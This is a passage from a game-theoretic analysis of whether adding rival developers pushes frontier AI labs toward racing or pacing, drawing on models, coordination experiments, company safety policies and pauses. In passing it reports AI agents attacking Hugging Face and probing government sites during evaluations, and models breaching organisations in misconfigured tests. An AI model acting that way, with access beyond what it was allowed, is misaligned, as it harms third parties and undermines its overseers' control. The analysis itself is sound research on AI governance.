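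The argument also assumes that each developer chooses its effort only once. When developers can watch one another and react over time, complementary payoffs don't guarantee such an orderly set of equilibria. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note this about their own model, which assumes complementarity in percentage terms.

### Adding a rival when efforts are substitutes

If efforts are substitutes, existing developers slow down when a newcomer arrives, but usually not by enough to lower total effort. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) describes games in which each player's payoff depends on its own effort and the sum of everyone's. These games have a single equilibrium if each player cuts its effort by less than one unit for every unit the others add.

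Suppose one existing developer cuts half a unit of effort for every unit a rival adds. If a newcomer adds 30 units, the existing developer cuts 15, and total effort rises by 15. The total also rises when there are several existing developers. They have a reason to cut only if the total rises, and if none of them cuts, the newcomer's effort raises it.

A newcomer could lower total effort if it caused another developer to stop entirely, and that developer had planned more effort than the newcomer added. Milgrom and Roberts discuss an oil-exploration game in which one company's early drilling encourages another to wait for the results. An AI developer might similarly let a rival release a new system first. If a developer planning 50 units of effort stopped completely because a newcomer was about to try the same approach with 20, the total would fall by 30. The drop might be temporary, however,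 because a successful test would give the waiting developer a reason to resume.

### How the response changes with the number of rivals

Adding a developer can by itself turn developers' efforts from strategic complements into substitutes. The table shows what a developer gains by switching from pacing to racing in the small game with a 30 per cent hazard.

| Rivals already racing | Gain with two developers in all | Gain with three |
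|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 6.7 |
| One | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Two | – | −3.3 |

With two developers, racing becomes more attractive when the other races, but with three it becomes less attractive with each rival that races, because the racers have to share the prize. The three-developer game therefore settles with two racing and one holding back.

A similar change lies behind Gan's condition, given earlier, for labs to follow a rival that slows down slightly. The hazard and discounting parts of a lab's logarithmic payoff don't depend on how its own speed interacts with a rival's. Only the prize links the two. Let w be the lab's chance of winning, Π the prize and B its stake. The proportional gain from a month's head start is κ times

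q = Πw(1 − w)/(B + Πw).

When a rival slows down, a lab's w rises, which affects q in two ways. If w is below one-half, a head start now changes the odds by more, so speed becomes more valuable. But the lab also expects to be richer, so a given gain matters less in proportion. An outsider speeds up because the effect on the odds is stronger, while a lab with a good chance of winning slows down too because the effect on its expected wealth is stronger.

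When N labs are level, w is 1/N and the two effects cancel at Π/B = N(N − 2), the threshold in that condition. The table uses Π/B = 3 and κ = 7.5 per cent, as in Gan's calibration. Its fourth column shows the value of a head start after a rival's slowdown has raised each remaining lab's chance of winning by a tenth, for example from 50 to 55 per cent.

| Labs | N(N − 2) | Value of a month's head start when level | Value after a rival slows | Response to a small slowdown |
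|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.25% | 2.10% | Slow down |
| 3 | 3 | 2.50% | 2.49% | None |
| 4 | 8 | 2.41% | 2.46% | Speed up |
| 5 | 15 | 2.25% | 2.33% | Speed up |

When one of two labs raises or lowers its safety effort, the other always does the same, whatever the prize, but this may not hold with three or more labs. A newcomer could therefore weaken the effect of one lab's good example on the others, even if it changed nothing else about the race.

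The responses for four and five labs assume that the labs can go faster, but in Gan's baseline they are already at full speed. The reversal would matter most when labs were holding some compute back, which is also when a good example would be most useful.

A large slowdown has a different effect because it practically removes a competitor. If one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, each of the others has an almost even chance of winning. They then behave more like labs in a two-lab race and cut their own shares from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the first lab cuts its share only to 10 per cent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 per cent and the risk falls to 68 per cent.

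Gan's labs are identical, but the formula suggests that real companies might respond differently. A lab with a one-in-four chance of winning follows a rival's slowdown if the prize is worth more than eight times its own stake. A start-up with little existing business has less reason to slow down on its own than a company with a large, profitable one, but it is more likely to meet this condition and so to follow a rival's slowdown.

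### What safety policies permit

Economists have tested for complementarity in other industries. Vives and Vravosinos cite research on Belgian manufacturing that found large firms respond strongly to competitors' prices, while small firms don't respond at all. They also cite a study that used the expansion of a credit registry in Argentina as a natural experiment. A similar test for AI would need an event that slowed one developer without revealing anything new to the others about the danger. It would also need data on how much compute each developer devotes to research. The public evidence on AI consists mainly of policies, statements and a few pauses.

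Some companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes these provisions. The reasoning is that people who want to misuse AI could use the competitor's model anyway, so the total risk would hardly change.

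GovAI doubts this for several reasons. A company can't easily measure a competitor's capabilities or be sure that its safeguards are weaker. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second poorly protected model adds to them. Standards could also erode, either suddenly, if one company's lapse releases many others from their commitments, or gradually, through small steps that nobody notices.

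These clauses are the clearest written sign that one developer's conduct can lead another to relax its safeguards. They become more dangerous as more developers join, because a single careless company can lower the standard for all the others. If each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a poorly protected model, a company with one rival has a 10 per cent chance of being allowed to relax its safeguards, and a company with four rivals has a 34 per cent chance.

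The clauses concern safeguards, though, which a company could weaken without doing any more capability research. They also permit a response without requiring one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) warns against confusing what a developer's policy claims with what it commits the developer to do. It also notes that OpenAI's framework influences other developers' standards, so companies may copy both caution and lapses from one another.

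Anthropic's policy on pausing bears more directly on speed. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A rival that closed the gap could therefore remove Anthropic's commitment to slow down, as one would expect of a policy written under strategic complementarity. But a company that had always intended to keep going might adopt the same wording to avoid breaking a promise, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic would have paused if its rivals had been slower.

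### What executives have said

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei also said in their January 2026 interview that they would like to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were among those who backed Amodei's call in September to pace the frontier. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require.

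Such statements are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a rival. A developer gains when its competitors slow down, so it has a reason to encourage them to do so even if it would then race ahead. Established companies may also favour limits that keep newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of existing firms.

A promise is more informative if keeping it requires a company to give something up. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Anthropic had committed to admitting embedded outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and that Altman had responded by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments would let outsiders see what each company is doing, but neither company promised a particular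 speed. This visibility could still help, because developers can respond to a rival's slowdown only if they know about it.

Support for an industry-wide slowdown wasn't unanimous. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied one wasn't necessary, though Meta had delayed its own model. His position would make sense if he thought each company could judge its own risks, but it gives rivals little reason to expect Meta to slow down if they do.

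### What the pauses show

Some companies have slowed parts of their work without an agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI had paused training again.

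These pauses are evidence against the view that no company can afford to slow down unless all its rivals do. The companies lost time by pausing, so the pauses are also more convincing than statements. But each company stopped only part of its work, and a developer willing to accept a delay of a few weeks may not accept one of a year.

Both companies had reasons to pause in the summer that had nothing to do with competition, so the pauses don't show that one company followed the other. Anthropic had also had incidents, and disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI's troubles gave its rivals new information about the danger, so if another developer had slowed down soon afterwards, it might have been reacting to the incident and not to OpenAI's lower speed.

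Product releases during a rival's pause wouldn't settle the matter either, because they depend on training that finished earlier. Better evidence would be whether other developers changed their research plans once OpenAI stopped, and changed them back when it resumed.

### Safety audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development.

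Because the companies signed together, the accord doesn't show how any of them would respond if a rival slowed down. Each may have been more willing to accept audits because the others did. They may equally have signed because the commitments required little of them, or because refusing a president's request would have harmed them more than signing.

Gan's model suggests that audits could lower the risk, but that labs would undo part of the benefit by going faster. For audits that make safety research more productive, the table compares the risk if three labs keep putting half their compute into capability research with the risk once they adjust that share.

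| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old speed | New research share | Risk at the new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The faster race offsets between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement. The same happens if the audits lead each lab to devote more compute to safety. When labs raise their safety share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent, they also raise their research share from 50 to 59 per cent, and the risk falls only to 67.5 per cent.

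This offset doesn't require labs to react to one another. Safer research reduces the danger each lab avoids by waiting another month, so each has less reason to wait even if its rivals keep their old pace. A general acceleration after the accord therefore wouldn't prove that efforts are complements.

The accord allows the four layers to become law later. That would make the audits binding, but each company would still choose its own speed.

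## Whether an added rival moves play towards racing or pacing

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the middle range of hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's model, payoffs alone don't determine which one developers will play. The result for supermodular games shows how a newcomer changes the slowest and fastest equilibria, but not which equilibrium the developers will play.

Economists have proposed several rules for predicting which equilibrium people will reach. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, compares the main ones with laboratory evidence and doubts that theory alone can settle the matter. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared purely theoretical work on coordination to trying to "prove, by purely formal deduction, that a particular joke is bound to be funny".

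### Rules for choosing between equilibria

Suppose a developer loses 40 by racing, through hurried work and extra chips, and 100 by being left behind. A developer that races is never left behind. If two developers both pace, neither loses anything. If one races, the other is better off racing too, because it then loses 40 instead of 100. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both developers race and one in which both pace.

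Payoff dominance is the rule that players choose the equilibrium that is better for all of them. Here that is pacing, where each developer loses nothing, rather than racing, where each loses 40. The rule assumes that each developer trusts the other to see this and act on it.

Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in 1988, accounts for possible mistakes about the other player. For each equilibrium, the amounts that the two players would each lose by departing from it alone are multiplied together. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A developer that races while the other paces loses 40 compared with pacing, so the product for pacing is 1,600. A developer that paces while the other races loses 60 compared with racing, so the product for racing is 3,600. Racing is therefore risk-dominant, although both developers would prefer the pacing equilibrium.

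With two identical players, the risk-dominant choice is the one that is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to race or pace. A developer with that belief expects to lose 50 by pacing and 40 by racing, so it races. If it expected to lose 60 by racing, it would pace.

The theory of global games leads to the same answer from a different starting point. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced it in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later extended it to games with many players. In a global game, no player knows the payoffs exactly. Each developer has a slightly inaccurate estimate of how damaging racing would be, and knows that its rival's estimate may differ.

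A developer that puts the cost above 100 will pace whatever it expects its rival to do. A developer with an estimate just below 100 knows that its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is about an even chance that the rival will pace. Pacing then has an expected loss of no more than about 50, which is less than its estimate of the cost, so this developer paces too. The same argument applies to a developer with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to 50. A similar chain runs up to 50, starting with a developer that would race even without a rival because it gains from racing itself. The two chains meet at 50, leaving one equilibrium, in which developers race if they put the cost below 50 and pace if they put it above.

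Models of adaptive learning don't assume that players work all this out in advance. In Crawford's model, each player starts with a guess, sees the group's result, and moves its next choice part of the way towards that result. Random differences between players represent their uncertainty about one another. These differences shrink with experience, and the group settles on an equilibrium that the earlier differences helped determine. Two groups playing the same game can therefore end up in different equilibria.

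Payoff dominance predicts pacing in this game for any number of developers. Under the other rules, adding a rival can change the prediction. Whether it shifts towards racing or pacing depends on how many fast rivals it takes to leave a slow developer behind.

### Is one fast rival enough?

Now suppose a developer loses 50 by racing, half of what it loses by being left behind. With two developers, each races if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to race. There are two natural ways to extend the game to more developers.

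In one version, a developer is left behind only if *all* its rivals race. For example, investors might tolerate a slow company but abandon one that is slower than everybody else. Suppose there are three developers, and each rival independently races with probability p. A developer that paces is left behind with probability p², so it expects to lose 100p². Racing is better when 100p² is more than 50, which happens when p is above 71 per cent.

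In the other version, a single racing rival is enough to make a developer that paces lose out. For instance, the first company to automate its own research might take the whole market, however many others were slow. With three developers, one that paces avoids this only if both rivals pace, which has a probability of (1 − p)². Racing is better when this probability is less than one-half, or when p is above 29 per cent.

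With n developers, the condition for racing is p^(n − 1) > ½ in the first version and (1 − p)^(n − 1) < ½ in the second.

| Developers | Chance of each rival racing above which a developer races, if all must race to leave it behind | The same, if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 71% | 29% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |

Adding rivals favours pacing in the middle column and racing in the last, even though the losses from racing and from being left behind are the same in both. Suppose a developer thinks each rival is 40 per cent likely to race. With one rival, it paces. With four, the chance that all of them race is about 3 per cent, which favours pacing in the middle column, but the chance that at least one races is 87 per cent, which favours racing in the last.

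In global games, the effects go in the same directions. A developer whose estimate is at the cut-off has no information about how that estimate ranks among the others', so it treats every possible number of racing rivals as equally likely. With three developers, it gives a one-third chance each to zero, one and two. If it is left behind only when both rivals race, it expects to lose 33 by pacing, which is less than the 50 it would lose by racing, so it paces. If one racing rival is enough to leave it behind, it expects to lose 67 by pacing, so it races.

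In intermediate cases with five developers, the threshold is 39 per cent if two racing rivals are enough to leave a developer behind, and 61 per cent if it takes three. A newcomer therefore makes racing more attractive if the number of racing rivals needed stays the same, and less attractive if that number rises by one with each newcomer.

The thresholds also assume that rivals decide independently. If they were certain to make the same choice, perhaps because they all followed the same government, the chance that one raced would equal the chance that all did. The threshold would then be 50 per cent for any number of developers. An industry-wide agreement might have a similar effect if companies expected it either to hold for everyone or to collapse completely.

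The few written policies on this point fit the version where one rival is enough to cause racing. A single competitor with weaker safeguards can trigger the clauses that let a company lower its own. Anthropic's commitment to pause depends on having a lead, which a single close competitor can remove. Investors and customers may react less strongly to one rival. Several AI companies stay in business without having the best model, which suggests that falling behind one rival doesn't always do a company serious harm.

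### When one racer endangers everyone

Suppose the game can now end in disaster. If anyone races, everyone survives with probability s, and further racers add no danger. This is the case where the hazard comes from the frontier. Each developer has a stake B. The racers split a prize Π equally, or all n developers do if nobody races.

If all pace, each developer gets Π/n + B. A developer that races alone gets the whole prize and keeps its stake if it survives, so it expects s(Π + B). Pacing is an equilibrium only if

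s ≤ (Π/n + B)/(Π + B).

With Π at 3 and B at 1, a developer that races alone expects 4s, where s is the probability of avoiding disaster. Two developers that pace get 2.5 each, so the probability of disaster must be at least 37.5 per cent for neither to gain by racing alone. Three developers that pace get 2 each, which raises the minimum to 50 per cent, and five get 1.6 each, which raises it to 60 per cent. As in the earlier small game, each added developer reduces the reward for pacing but not the reward for racing alone.

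Everyone racing is an equilibrium at any level of danger, because once a rival is racing, a player who holds back gives up the prize without making anyone safer. Tan's players deploy for much the same reason.

Suppose the probability of disaster is 70 per cent, so s is 0.3. Both equilibria now exist with two, three or five developers, and each developer must decide how much to trust the others. Let q be the probability it assigns to each rival pacing.

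With one rival, the four possible payoffs are:

- **Both pace:** 1.5 + 1 = 2.5
- **Only the rival races:** 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- **Only this developer races:** 0.3 × 4 = 1.2
- **Both race:** 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75

Pacing is worth 2.5q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 2.2q. Racing is worth 1.2q + 0.75(1 − q), or 0.75 + 0.45q. The two are equal when 1.75q = 0.45, so the developer paces if q is at least 26 per cent.

With two rivals, let q be the probability that each one paces, independently of the other. Pacing is worth 2 to the developer if both rivals pace and 0.3 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.3 + 1.7q². Racing is worth 1.2 if neither rival races, 0.75 if one does and 0.6 if both do, so its expected value is 0.6 + 0.3q + 0.3q². The developer paces if pacing has at least as high an expected value as racing, which means 1.4q² − 0.3q − 0.3 ≥ 0. This holds when q is at least about 58 per cent.

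The general condition is

q^(n − 1) × (Π/n + B − sB) ≥ sΠ(1 + q + … + q^(n − 1))/n.

| Developers | Lowest disaster probability at which all can pace | Trust needed in each rival at 70% | Chance that all rivals pace at that level of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 50% | 58% | 34% |
| 5 | 60% | 84% | 51% |

Most of the increase in the third column comes from having more rivals to trust. If a developer always needed a 26 per cent chance that all its rivals would pace, the trust it needed in each rival would still rise to 51 per cent with three developers and 71 per cent with five. The rest comes from changes in the rewards, mainly the smaller share of the prize that each developer gets when all of them pace.

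Developers that thought each rival 70 per cent likely to pace would therefore pace in an industry of three and race in an industry of five. The probability of disaster would rise from zero to 70 per cent, even though the two newcomers would add no danger beyond what a single racer creates.

The result is similar if a developer treats every possible number of racing rivals as equally likely, as in a global game. The developer paces if the probability of disaster is above about 55 per cent with two developers, 69 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five. But the full global-game argument for a single equilibrium doesn't apply, because it requires a level of danger at which a developer would pace whatever it expected its rivals to do, and this game has no such level.

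The example assumes that a single racer is enough to endanger everyone, and that each company that paces receives less as the number of pacing companies grows. Both assumptions count against crowded industries. The first seems hard to avoid if one lab's loss of control could harm all the others. The second is less certain, because a newcomer might bring in new customers instead of taking a share of the existing market.

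### Large groups and the weakest link

Laboratory experiments have tested how the number of players affects coordination, though most of them weren't about AI. The best known is by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. They then learned the lowest effort that anyone had chosen, and played again, usually for ten rounds. Crawford gives the payoff in dollars for each round as

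0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort).

Each person earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any common effort level is an equilibrium, because working harder than the others wastes effort and working less hard lowers everyone's payoff, including one's own.

Payoff dominance predicts that everyone will choose 7. In all seven large groups, however, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and 12 of 14 reached the best equilibrium. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), combines these results with those of later experiments on similar games:

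| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The danger in an AI race is more likely to depend on the fastest company, so a crowded AI industry would probably speed up. The tendency of large groups to choose low effort would slow the industry if effort meant capability research and the slowest company determined what everyone gained.

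A company's restraint can be scored as 8 minus its speed, so a company at the top speed of 7 has a restraint of 1, and one at the lowest speed of 1 has a restraint of 7. If the fastest company determines the danger, everyone's safety depends on the lowest restraint in the industry. If restraint is also costly to the company that exercises it, the payoff formula is the same as in the experiment, with restraint in place of effort. Pairs of companies would then usually settle on full restraint, while large groups would fall to the minimum, with every company racing.

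This also follows from the reasoning about trust. Crawford explains the experiment through the stag hunt, in which each hunter chooses between hunting a stag with the others and catching rabbits alone. The stag is worth 2 to each hunter, but if anyone stays out, it escapes and those who hunted it get nothing. Rabbits are worth 1 for certain. A hunter should therefore go after the stag only if there is at least an even chance that *all* the others will. For that, the chance that each of the others joins must be at least 50 per cent with two hunters, 71 per cent with three and 84 per cent with five. Crawford notes that most people join the hunt in small groups but not in large ones.

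Adaptive learning is another reason groups keep getting worse. Suppose players all aim for the same effort, but their actual choices are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. The lower of two choices averages 0.56 below the target, and the lowest of 15 averages 1.74 below. Players then adjust towards the lowest choice, so large groups move down faster. If players adjusted towards the highest choice, as companies chasing the frontier might, the same variation would move large groups up faster.

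How much harm a reckless member does to a group also depends on how payoffs are set. In other experiments that Crawford discusses, the payoffs of nine people depended on their median effort. One person can't move the median if the other eight choose the same effort. A careless new company would likewise do less harm if the danger depended on the typical company's speed, but that assumption fits poorly with a disaster that one company could cause alone.

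Restraint is harder to sustain in the AI race than in the experiment in one respect: no participant in the laboratory could gain by being the only one to show less restraint, whereas an AI company that races while others hold back may win the prize. Large groups failed to coordinate even without that temptation. On the other hand, AI companies can talk to one another, and Weber cites research in which communication helped small groups. Large groups still found coordination difficult when they could communicate. Weber also cites studies in which different incentives improved coordination in groups of seven or eight.

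Because only a handful of companies lead the industry, the most relevant comparison is between groups of two and three. The share of groups at the best outcome fell from 86 per cent with two players to 18 per cent with three, a much larger drop than any at larger group sizes. People played for less than about a dollar a round, so the exact figures don't carry over to companies with billions at stake. But the results show that adding one person can make coordination much harder when everyone depends on the least cooperative member.

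### Adding members slowly

Large organisations do manage to coordinate outside the laboratory, and Weber's explanation is that most of them start small. A pair can easily establish a habit of high effort, and newcomers who know about that habit may keep to it.

He tested this with groups of 12 students and a slightly different payoff table. Each person earned $0.90 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.30 if everyone chose 1, while someone who chose 7 when another chose 1 lost $0.30. Five control groups started with all 12 members. Another 12 groups started with two active players and added the rest on a schedule everyone knew, almost always one at a time. In nine of these growing groups, newcomers knew the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone was aware of this. In the other three, newcomers waited in a separate room and learned nothing about earlier rounds.

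The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five control groups. It also fell to 1 in the three growing groups with uninformed newcomers by the time they had eight members. The nine groups with informed newcomers did better. In their first round with all 12 members, the lowest choice was 7 in three groups, 5, 4 and 3 in one group each, and 1 in the remaining three.

Growing slowly therefore helped but was far from reliable. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the contrast makes it seem, because members of a group influence one another. When Weber counts each group as a single observation, the differences between the informed groups and the others are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

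Adding members remained risky even in groups that grew slowly. Of the 34 drops in the lowest choice that Weber counts, 24 coincided with the arrival of a new member. In one group, people came to expect the lowest choice to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their own choices in anticipation. AI companies could do the same. If each expected a new competitor to set off a faster race, they might all speed up when one arrived, even if the newcomer had planned to be careful.

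Weber also describes an experiment in which a participant acted as manager and decided when to add members. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and the lowest choice dropped. Two of them started again with smaller groups, grew more slowly, and reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

These results suggest that adding a rival AI company would do the least harm if the existing companies were already pacing, the newcomer knew this, and companies arrived one at a time. No manager controls when AI companies start up, though a government that licensed frontier developers could influence the timing somewhat. Companies would also find it difficult to show newcomers a record of restraint while keeping most of their research secret. Weber's method offers no way to rescue a large group that has already settled on the worst outcome, so it would help little once all the companies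 were racing.

A later experiment let people choose which groups to join. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports that large groups with efficient outcomes emerged in most of the communities it studied. Players could leave a group or merge it with another, and larger groups offered greater potential rewards. Small seed groups established a norm of maximum effort and trust that nobody would panic after a brief dip. The result is less encouraging for AI, because a careful company that leaves an industry association with reckless members would still be exposed to any disaster they cause.

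### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play an AI race, which 340 people finished. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more currency units in that round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

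The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and the two shared the prize if they tied. A winner, or a player who tied, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A setback never affected the other player, so the experiment had no shared hazard.

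From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference.

The high rate of Unsafe choices is less reckless than it might look, because one Unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even in the most dangerous version, that one choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. But if both players always chose Unsafe in that version, each could expect about 7 units, compared with 59 if both always played Safe.

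Players tended to copy their opponents. In the researchers' fullest model, if a player had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next, that chance was about 65 per cent when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. We would expect this if efforts are strategic complements, but part of it may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In a separate model that allows for such differences, the chance is about 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers caution that these findings are exploratory and don't establish cause and effect.

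The evidence for the paper's title is more limited. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead made them less likely to choose Unsafe. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the estimated effect is small and in the opposite direction. Falling behind therefore seems to have encouraged risk-taking mainly after both players had chosen Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han also model how strategies might spread if players imitated more successful ones. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the model favours always playing Unsafe. At 60 per cent, it favours starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent, and at 90 per cent, starting with Safe and then copying. The participants' choices changed much less than this. The model matches them only if it assumes a lot of random behaviour and a weak tendency to imitate success. Greater danger may therefore move real players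 from racing to pacing less than a model based on imitating success predicts.

Every race had two players, so the experiment provides no evidence on how a third would affect play. A follower with several rivals might copy the fastest, the slowest or the majority. If followers copy the fastest, one reckless newcomer could lead everyone else to race.

### Language models in larger races

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race and added versions with three, four and five players. In two-player races, the models differed far more from one another than the human averages did across levels of risk. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 per cent, compared with a human average of 56 per cent.

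The researchers ran the larger races with two of OpenAI's small models, each playing against copies of itself. They ran ten races for each combination of model, number of players and level of risk, for a total of 180.

| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models played Unsafe most often with four players, but neither showed a steady trend. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe play varied little, while GPT-5-nano's rose from three players to four, then fell part of the way back with a fifth. A player loses the prize if even one rival is faster, so the reasoning about thresholds implies that Unsafe play should increase as players join. These results don't clearly support that prediction.

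They don't refute it either, because other things changed along with the number of players. In the larger races, players divide a fixed benefit each round. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 in a two-player race, 0.33 with three players and 0 with four, and loses 0.2 with five. The instructions are also longer in races with more players. Pham and colleagues therefore don't claim to have measured the effect of group size.

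GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 55 per cent of the time in the two-player races and 84 per cent of the time in the larger ones. The difference could come from how the researchers set up the experiments rather than from the added rival, because the study has no two-player races run under matching conditions.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. A personality instruction telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, instead of highly averse to it, raised that model's share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

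## What standard race models leave out

The table compares the main race models discussed so far with two models of races between states. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what rivals know about each other's progress. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines the gap between a leader and a laggard.

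| Model | Developers | What each chooses | Who bears the hazard | Several equilibria? | What selects among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | Safety level | All | One studied | – |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | Split between speed and safety | All | One studied | – |
| Gan | Any number | Research share of compute | All | Not ruled out | Gan studies symmetric ones |
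| Tan | Two | When to deploy | Both | One studied | – |
| Choi and colleagues | Two | Release now or wait | The firm at fault, and the public | Yes | Firms reach the one they prefer |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Two | When to stop for good | Both | Yes | Nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two | Speed at every moment | Both | Yes, at intermediate hazard | Nothing |
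| Fernández Domingos and Han | Two | Safe or Unsafe each round | Only the developer itself | Yes, at intermediate risk | Imitation of success |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two | Safety level | Both | No | – |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two, with an extension to three | When to deploy, and how powerful a version | Both | Sometimes | Authors take the safest |

Analyses of models that allow any number of developers focus on a single equilibrium, while models with several equilibria mostly have two developers. So none of them shows whether adding a rival would move an industry from racing to pacing. Most also leave out at least one of four things that could affect the answer: repeated interaction, entry and exit, differences among developers, and private information.

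### Repeated dealings

Companies that compete year after year can punish one another for breaking an unspoken agreement. In the standard example, N identical firms sell the same product and set their prices each period. If they all charge a high price, the whole market is worth M per period and each firm earns M/N. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole M for one period, but a price war then leaves every firm with nothing.

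The discount factor, δ (delta), is the value today of receiving 1 next period. Sharing the market for ever is worth M/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or M/(N(1 − δ)). No firm gains by undercutting if

M/(N(1 − δ)) ≥ M, hence δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The threshold for δ is 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five. Each added firm reduces the others' share of the gains from cooperating, but not what they could gain by cheating. A period is the time rivals take to notice and respond, so faster detection brings δ closer to 1 and makes cooperation easier.

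A disaster that could end the game at any time makes the future count for less. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this each period whatever the firms do, the effective discount factor falls from 0.85 to 0.765, which is high enough for four firms to cooperate but not five.

In an AI race, the danger depends on what developers do. Suppose the industry earns 100 each period. If all developers hold back, they share it equally and there is no risk of disaster. If any developer races, a disaster ends the game with probability p before anyone is paid, and p is the same however many race. If there is no disaster, the racers share the 100 and the others earn nothing. Once anyone has raced, everyone races in every later period. That threat is credible because a developer that held back alone would give up its income without making anyone safer.

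Writing s for 1 − p, pacing holds if

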